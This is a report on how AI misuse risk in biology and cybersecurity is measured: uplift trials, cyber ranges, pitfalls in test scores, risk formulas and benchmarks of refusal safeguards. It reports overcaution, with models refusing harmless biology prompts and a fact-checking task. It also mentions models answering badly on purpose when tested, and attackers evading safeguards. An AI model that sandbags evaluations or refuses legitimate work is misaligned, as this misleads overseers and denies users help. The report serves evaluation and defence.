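This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it doesn't measure that effect. The 29 people who got the choice right may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have succeeded less often than those 29 even with correct advice. And people who get past one obstacle with a model's help may still fail at the next, which in this trial was producing the virus.

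SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than a trial. The cell-growing task gives them some support, because more than half the people without AI completed it even though experts had expected it to depend on tacit knowledge. However, the low success rate across the core tasks limits how much that result shows.

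The trials also leave out most people with some training. The 2026 review suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice and could check this only for the cell-growing task.

### What real misuse reveals

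Records of actual misuse involve real attackers, but they lack a comparison group. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the cases involved researchers seeking help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, although Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to determine.

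Anthropic concluded from the cases that state actors of concern are associated with serious dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, though it did not treat the cases as evidence that Claude was already making biological threats imminent. These actors are very different from the volunteers in the trials. If a model saves a trained team a month of work, a test of whether undergraduates can grow cells won't detect it.

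Attackers also combine products. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found the militant group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. The two novice trials allowed for this by offering models from several companies. A developer that tests only its own model may miss what a user could do by checking one model's answer against another's.

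### From puzzles to networks in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity testers can reproduce much more of a real attack than biosecurity testers can. An attack on a test machine uses the same commands as an attack on a live one. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

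The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The puzzle's author hides a piece of secret text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and the model scores by retrieving it. These puzzles are quick to run and easy to mark. But each is guaranteed to have a solution, usually on one small system, while a real attacker may spend days on a target with no usable flaw. A puzzle also ends when the model breaks in, which is often an early step in a real intrusion.

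Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps. One range at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 32 steps. In 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step attacks of this kind. Over many steps, small differences in reliability lead to large differences in how often a model completes the whole attack. In a simplified case where each step is independent and the model has one try at each, a model that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps completes all 32 in 19 per cent of runs. A model that succeeds at 98 per cent of steps completes all 32 in 52 per cent of runs, though the two would score almost the same on single-step puzzles.

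Testers also have to decide what to count. Suppose one model always stops after 24 steps, while another finishes all 32 in half its runs and stops after 16 in the rest. Both average 24 steps, but only the second ever takes over the network. For a threshold about complete, unaided attacks, the share of completed runs matters more than the average number of steps. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent runs.

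The most important thing missing from AISI's ranges is an active defender, a person or system that detects and responds to an intrusion while it is under way. Without one, a model's score doesn't suffer if it acts in ways that would be easy to detect. If a defender had a 3 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only 38 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and the 52 per cent success rate in the example above would fall to about 20 per cent.

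A range without defenders may be a fair stand-in for a small firm where nobody reads the security alerts, but it is a much poorer one for a bank. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably" well-protected targets and its Critical threshold to well-protected ones, so completing an undefended range is better evidence that a model meets the High threshold than the Critical one. Adding defenders would help, but a model that beats one simulated security team may have found a weakness specific to that simulation.

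Testers can measure a model's ability to find software flaws on real software, without a simulation. OpenAI's researchers did this when they used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, which millions of people use. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents during AISI's tests showed, by accident, that models can also act against real organisations. Biology has no safe equivalent to either kind of evidence.

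### What can spoil a score

A score may be a poor trigger for safety measures even if the test covers the right skill. One problem is saturation, when models reach the highest score that a test can usefully record. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio used the harder version, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

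A gain of nine points therefore did not show up on the easier version. A saturated test can show that a model is above a low threshold, but not how close it is to a higher one. Developers have to replace tests before they saturate and run old models on the new tests so that scores remain comparable.

Weak prompting or missing tools make a score too low. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, although a picture may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice of the same sort would probably not be enough. A developer's own testers can make similar mistakes if they test a model in a plain chat window when customers will connect it to software. According to the 2026 review, AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments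 and laboratory automation.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. One pre-release model scored 56.2 per cent when SecureBio tested it on practical molecular biology. Only Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher, but it had refused more than half of the questions, and its score covered only those it answered. If a model refuses 55 out of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 45 right, it scores 67 per cent on the questions it answered but 30 per cent on the whole test. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30 to 85 per cent.

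Turner ran into the same behaviour when he asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review against the papers he had cited. Nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, and he finished the checking himself. Someone testing those models with the same safeguards on could have mistaken the refusals for a lack of knowledge.

A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do by answering badly on purpose. Testers can check for this by comparing its scores on dangerous-sounding questions with those on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. Lower scores on the dangerous-sounding questions would be suspicious, but refusal training can also cause them, so testers would need a version of the model without that training.

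Questions that leaked into the training data usually make a model look more capable than it is. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping questions private, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are good. Poor prompting makes a model look less capable, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. A test with both could overstate or understate the model's ability, and averaging it with other tests won't show which.

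### What developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can look for such faults only if developers describe their tests in detail. STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of what to report about chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers what threat a test relates to, how its authors built and scored it, which safeguards were on, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how uncertain the scores are and how people did on the same questions. It also covers how the developer interpreted the results, including how much time staff had to do so before release and whether they disagreed.

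Some of these details could help an attacker, so the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it instead. The standard grades how well a test is described, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad benchmark. The first version also doesn't score uplift trials or red-teaming, which are often more directly relevant to the thresholds.

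Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. They chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but none met nearly that many for any single test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

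The omissions limited what readers could conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model had. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question, so readers could not tell whether the test required reasoning or just recall.

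All three assessors helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it takes some subjective judgement. Two of them usually graded each test independently, and they let the companies' safety teams respond before settling the grades. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison shows what developers chose to disclose, not whether they would follow STREAM.

Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. No developer fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. None stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Without that, a developer can interpret almost any score as below its threshold.

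## How can a score be turned into an estimate of harm?

Analysts can turn a test score into an estimate of harm by building a risk model of the steps that lead to it. They first put numbers on each step for attackers without AI, then estimate how much those numbers would change if the attackers had a model with a given score. Few experiments measure these changes directly, so most of the numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' numerical judgements. The results so far are rough, and informed people's estimates of the probability of the same catastrophe can differ by a factor of 200.

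### The formula

For a deliberate attack, expected yearly harm is the product of four things:

*H* = *N* × *A* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>) × *D*

*N* is the number of actors who try this kind of attack, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. Each *p* is the probability that the attacker completes one step, given that they completed the earlier steps. This condition matters because an attacker who has already broken into a network is probably more skilled than one who failed, and so more likely to complete the next step. *H* is an average over many possible years. For a rare catastrophe, the harm in most years would be zero.

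A test score can change the estimate of every factor. A capable model might lead more people to attempt attacks, let each of them attack more targets, make particular steps easier, or help attackers choose richer victims. Analysts therefore need to judge separately what a given score implies for each factor.

### SaferAI's pilot study

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, first tried this with a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware, spreads through the network and gains administrator rights. It then steals data or money, or demands a ransom.

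The experts estimated only the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. The researchers chose this step because it depends on coding, which several benchmarks test. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the model's full abilities by getting around its safeguards or obtaining its weights.

The scores came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which is a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles relevant to malware, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle its model could solve.

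The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Each expert spent seven and a half minutes reading about a puzzle and writing down a first estimate. The experts then discussed the puzzle for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise their estimates, which the researchers later combined. The discussion is meant to help experts clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 per cent to 30 per cent after the discussion.

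Of the twenty experts invited to the panel, eleven accepted and nine took part, two of whom left after the first hour. The researchers also excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five for the harder puzzles. The researchers split the experts into two teams, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the group's chance of success without a language model at 25 per cent, and all the experts started from that baseline.

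| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded from the averages that the models of the time raised the probability from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

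Of the five experts who assessed the hardest puzzle, two gave a final answer of 38 per cent, two said 70 and one said 75, so no answer fell between 40 and 65. The published range describes the average of two opposing views.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware work involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well for that work. The groups discussed the puzzles separately, which may have widened the gap between their estimates. On the fourth puzzle, one member of group A raised an estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after talking to colleagues who had said 55 and 60.

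The procedure had other faults. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. They also had to guess how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the puzzle every time or only once. A puzzle may also have taken people a long time because it was tedious, and solving such a puzzle is weaker evidence of a model's skill.

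Models have improved a great deal since the pilot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in 2024 and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60 per cent by October 2025. The best models of late 2026 very probably solve all or nearly all of it, since GPT-6 Cyber can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. If so, Cybench is saturated, and the relevant estimate is now 40 to 65 per cent.

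### A change in one step

The table puts the pilot's estimates into the formula. Only the malware probabilities come from the study, and every other input is invented.

| | Without AI | With a model from the time of the pilot | With a model that solves Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups (invented) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year (invented) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the network (invented) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
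| Chance that the malware works (pilot) | 25% | 30–35% | 40–65% |
| Chance of then achieving the aim (invented) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per success (invented) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 5 | 6–7 | 8–13 |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $120–140 million | $160–260 million |

Because the formula only multiplies, total harm rises in the same proportion as the step that changed. The model that solves Cybench makes the malware step 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed, so total harm becomes 1.6 to 2.6 times as large.

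Moderate increases in several factors multiply into a large increase in expected harm. Suppose the malware works half the time, and the model also doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of getting into the network from 10 per cent to 15. Expected harm is then $600 million, six times the baseline, although no factor has more than doubled.

The less often attackers already succeed at a step, the more a model's help with it can increase harm. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect model can increase total harm by only 11 per cent, but if they succeed 2 per cent of the time, a model could in principle increase it fiftyfold. Evaluators therefore learn most from testing the steps at which attackers usually fail.

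The same arithmetic gives an estimate of residual risk. The table assumes that every group gets full use of the model. Suppose instead that safeguards keep four out of five groups from using it for malware, so that those four succeed 25 per cent of the time and the fifth succeeds 65 per cent of the time. The average is then 33 per cent, and the expected harm is $132 million. The safeguards have removed $128 million of the $160 million that the model would have added, but they don't reduce the original $100 million, which is the harm expected without the model.

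### From one step to a whole scenario

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating every factor in a scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity, this gave 560 combinations, so the researchers kept a few that were plausible, mostly familiar from past attacks, and likely to change with AI.
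2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline without AI from past incidents and statistics, and have a specialist review it.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor. It should be relevant, well regarded and still too hard for the best models.
5. Ask experts to estimate each factor at about five levels of AI capability, each represented by the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve.
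6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

In the second stage, researchers have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to think about and to match with a benchmark. But a model that lists specific ways of getting in omits any others, while an expert who estimates the overall chance of getting in can allow for every route that attackers have used. More steps also mean more work for the experts.

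Some steps can be completed by more than one route. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with success probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With probabilities of 20 and 30 per cent, that is 44 per cent. If trying one route rules out the other, analysts use only the probability for the route the attacker chooses.

To test the third-stage review, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and an expert may notice a planted error more easily than a figure that is slightly wrong.

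The questions in the fifth stage are more precise than those in the pilot. "Solving" a task now means succeeding more than nine times in ten. For each factor and level, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies in that range. Experts may take weeks to answer instead of two hours.

In the sixth stage, a computer draws one value for every factor from a single expert's ranges and multiplies them, then repeats this many times across different experts. This produces a distribution of possible harms, which lets analysts make statements such as "a 10 per cent probability of more than $1 billion in yearly damage". Using one expert at a time prevents the computer from combining one person's belief that attacks are common but do little damage with another's belief that they are rare but very damaging.

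### Nine cybersecurity models

SaferAI applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The work took so much expert time that human panellists estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Murray and colleagues asked 43 specialists to take part, and nine agreed. A complete set of answers required 50 estimates per person, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels.

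For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human one. Its probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human estimates, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in harm was far larger, and could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The models for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the effect of AI.

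In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI, and it rose further for a hypothetical model that solved all the benchmark tasks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four factors in the formula accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, so a developer that tracks only the success rate of attacks would miss part of the harm.

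Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the AI of that time, but the benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws), don't test the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts attributed the increase to the models' skill at writing personal emails and gathering information about victims. They had to infer this skill from scores on technical tasks.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. It was also partly a statistical accident, because the baseline ranges included a small chance of very large values and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that excluded them.

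Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of costing $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of costing $100 million. The average cost is $10.9 million. An estimator who thinks only of the typical case might answer "$1 million to $3 million". The midpoint of that range is about four-fifths below the average, even though the estimator does not believe that attacks have become less harmful.

The human panel made mistakes too. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. The models also hold defences fixed, and the nine scenarios cover only part of the total risk from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities, for example by showing defenders which steps AI makes easier.

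### The probability of an epidemic

Biologists have no yearly record of attacks like the one for ransomware. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore asked participants for the final probability directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

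Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for several hypothetical situations. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Situation | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
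| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but mitigations are in place | 0.4% |

The mitigations were a requirement for frontier developers to keep their weights private, safeguards against attempts to get around a model's refusals, and a legal duty on DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk without these measures and 0.1 with them, so the experts expected the package to remove roughly nine-tenths of the added risk. We can't tell from this estimate which measure would reduce the risk most, or whether the same package would lower the 1.5 per cent in the virology scenario to 0.4.

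Under the formula, a 0.3 per cent annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5 per cent chance means at least 1,500. These are minimum figures because such an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

The researchers tested models on the Virology Capabilities Test and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team, which the median participant had not expected until after 2030. The experts' estimate of a 1.5 per cent yearly risk depended on what they thought such a score would imply, so o3's result does not establish that the risk is now that high. Someone who expects a model to reach this score in the 2030s may imagine a system that is also much better at everything else. The same person might give a lower figure after seeing o3 reach it in 2025 and knowing its other limits.

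A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they were known. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with language models. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30 and 40 per cent, compared with 8 and 16 per cent for the superforecasters.

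Participants in the first study underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, and those in the second overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. People would be likely to make both errors if they overestimated how closely high scores and practical help go together.

The trial changed opinions about the risk of an outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Before the results, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The starting median matches the one in the earlier study, but the match means little because Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and they included laboratory accidents.

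The forecasters also estimated the yearly risk if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the forecasters' estimate, presumably because they think a lack of laboratory skill is only one of several things that stop people from causing an outbreak.

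### Objections to the numbers

Estimates of the annual chance of such an outbreak range from 0.005 per cent, or about once in 20,000 years, to 1 per cent, or once in a century. A median does not show this spread, and some critics would say that estimates so far apart are no basis for policy. However, the disagreement would exist even if nobody recorded it, and a risk model can help researchers find its source. In SaferAI's pilot, the disagreement was about whether skill at puzzles carries over to messier work. Researchers could test this in a trial that compares people building harmless stand-in software with and without a model. Murray and colleagues recommend studies of this kind over more puzzles.

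A harder problem is that forecasters of catastrophes get almost no feedback. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. The first estimate implies a 97 per cent chance of a decade without an epidemic, and the second implies an 86 per cent chance, so ten years without one would only slightly favour the first estimate. Forecasters can be tested on intermediate events, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial, but someone who predicts trial results well may still be poor at judging how many people want to start an epidemic.

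Risk models can be checked against more evidence in cybersecurity than in biosecurity because cyberattacks happen every day. If a model predicts that yearly losses will grow tenfold and they hardly change, there is good reason to revise it. Even then, the mistake would be hard to find, because many victims hide attacks, failed attempts often leave no public trace, and criminals and defenders keep changing their methods.

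The formula can also give the wrong answer when its factors are correlated. Each step is already conditional on the ones before it, so analysts don't have to assume that the steps are independent. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose there could be either 100 attackers, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, or 300, each with a 3 per cent chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 200, by the average chance, 2 per cent, gives four successes. But the first case gives one success on average and the second gives nine, so the true average is five. Analysts who ignore such correlations will usually underestimate the harm.

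Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the six inputs in the worked example were double its true value, the estimate would be 64 times too high, although independent errors would partly cancel out. A developer that lowered every input by a fifth, each time with a plausible reason, would report about a quarter of the harm. Readers can't see any of this in a figure such as "$132 million", and they may trust it more than the word "moderate".

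Those who favour numerical estimates reply that verbal thresholds depend on the same guesses, but the guesses are left unstated. Two people can sign a statement that uplift is not "significant" even if one means that attacks would increase by less than 10 per cent and the other means that they would increase less than tenfold. Murray and colleagues add that such a statement is hard to prove wrong from later events, so the people who make it learn little from their mistakes.

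This reply is a good reason to publish estimates with their inputs and ranges, but the estimates are still too inaccurate for one total to determine whether an AI model is safe to release. Comparisons within a risk model are more reliable than its totals. If the worked example should have had 1,000 criminal groups instead of 100, every dollar figure in it is ten times too low. But the AI model that solves Cybench would still multiply the harm by 1.6 to 2.6, and safeguards that kept it from four groups in five would still remove four-fifths of the increase. A developer can therefore use a rough risk model to choose between safeguards, but needs a more accurate one to show that the remaining harm is below a fixed limit.

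## How well do the recommended mitigations work?

Refusal training and classifiers can stop most straightforward requests for dangerous biological help, but only a few models refuse that reliably. When SecureBio tested 52 models, the strictest refused 96 per cent of the dangerous requests and the most permissive refused 6 per cent. There is much less evidence about how well account monitoring, trusted access and weight security work, because it is hard to count the attackers they miss or deter.

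Developers' frameworks rarely specify how well a safety measure has to work. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic described its measures as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards.

### Which attackers each measure slows

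The Frontier Model Forum groups mitigations for biological risks by function: limiting the knowledge a model contains, shaping its answers, detecting misuse, controlling who can use the model, and strengthening defences outside the company. The Forum doesn't claim to know the best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

Several of the recommended mitigations were still experimental in July 2025. Developers can try to make a trained model unlearn dangerous knowledge, but other people may be able to restore it with modest effort. Developers could also build specialized models, such as one that excels at medical diagnosis and knows little that would help with weapons, but they would need a separate model for each use. They could also teach a model plausible falsehoods about dangerous procedures, but these might mislead honest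 researchers too.

| Measure | Attackers it slows most | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | People who depend on a public model | Changes what the model says, not what it knows |
| Classifiers | People who depend on a public model | Block some legitimate research and delay answers |
| Training-data filtering | People with no other source of expertise | Removes useful biology as well |
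| Account monitoring | People who need help over weeks or months | Intrudes on privacy and can flag honest researchers |
| Trusted access | Individuals without a credible institution behind them | Shuts out some honest users |
| Weight security | Organised groups and states | Does nothing about misuse through the developer's own service |
| DNA-synthesis screening | People who have to order DNA | Needs complete databases and the cooperation of suppliers |
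| Faster patching | Attackers who exploit announced flaws | Needs many organisations to act quickly |

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training rewards a model for the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. A classifier estimates the probability that each request or answer is harmful, and the system blocks those that score above a cut-off the developer chooses. A lower cut-off blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones.

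Safety training and request filtering can both have large effects. In tests reported in *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), training on preferred answers reduced the share of successful attacks from 59.7 per cent to 3.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 1 to 5 per cent). Stricter filtering of live requests reduced successful attacks further but produced more false alarms. Even a 3 per cent failure rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying. With 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60 per cent.

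Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. That figure means little without the refusal rate for harmless questions, because a model that refused every question about biology would score 100 per cent and be useless to biologists.

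### SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark

BioTIER measures both errors. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Every prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
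- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on research that has legitimate uses but could also do harm. Models should refuse these for the general public and answer them for verified researchers.
- Related Biology has 144 prompts that models should always answer. Some are about ordinary biology, and others ask harmless questions about subjects such as virology and biosafety.

The researchers put each prompt to each model ten times. A response counted as an answer if it contained the specific content the prompt requested, even if the model added warnings or left part of it out. Three other AI models judged the responses, and all three agreed on about 96 per cent of them. The benchmark gives each model two scores: the share of prompts in the first two sets that it refused, and the share in the third set that it answered.

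Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of the 52 models, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. Only Anthropic models refused more than 90 per cent of the dangerous prompts, though the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused just 41.1 per cent. Most of the harmless prompts that the strictest models refused bordered on dangerous topics, so these models refuse a smaller share of ordinary biology questions than of these harmless prompts.

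The benchmark also showed developers where to look for gaps. One theme, which the researchers do not name, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

In July 2026, the researchers repeated the test on four models, only weeks after the first run.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
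|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini's improvement coincided with new filtering by Google's service, which had blocked none of the prompts in the first run. All four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. Google therefore made its model much safer with almost no measurable effect on legitimate users. But the safeguards on two other models weakened within weeks, so a developer that tests its safeguards only at release may soon be relying on outdated results.

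BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the information people could get, not as a measure of uplift. The prompts are single questions in English, written without any attempt to defeat the safeguards, and determined attackers would get more answers. The UK's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

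### Do the benchmarks agree?

Another benchmark shows how little a refusal rate reveals by itself. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, examine how models respond to biological research prompts. Nine models refused at least 95 per cent of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 91 per cent for Kimi K2.6. The researchers rank models by a statistic called Youden's *J*:

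*J* = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous prompts has a *J* of 0.92 if it refuses 3 per cent of harmless ones, and 0.04 if it refuses 91 per cent of them.

*J* is better than a refusal rate, but it gives equal weight to the rates of answering dangerous prompts and refusing harmless ones. On BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a *J* of about 0.73 and Grok 4.20, in its May run, at least 0.75. Grok would rank higher even though it answered more than five times as many dangerous prompts as Claude. A guideline meant to prevent catastrophes should instead set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and, among the models that meet it, recommend the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests.

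The benchmarks can also contradict each other. *RefusalBench* makes Kimi K2.6 look extremely cautious, but on BioTIER it refused fewer than 30 per cent of the dangerous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The two teams used different prompts and may have accessed the model through different services. If a guideline required only "a high refusal rate on a recognised benchmark", a developer could choose a benchmark its model passed.

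Safeguards also seem to do worse on long tasks than on single questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. The tests included 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose danger is not obvious from the request. The agents refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the dangerous ones. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones.

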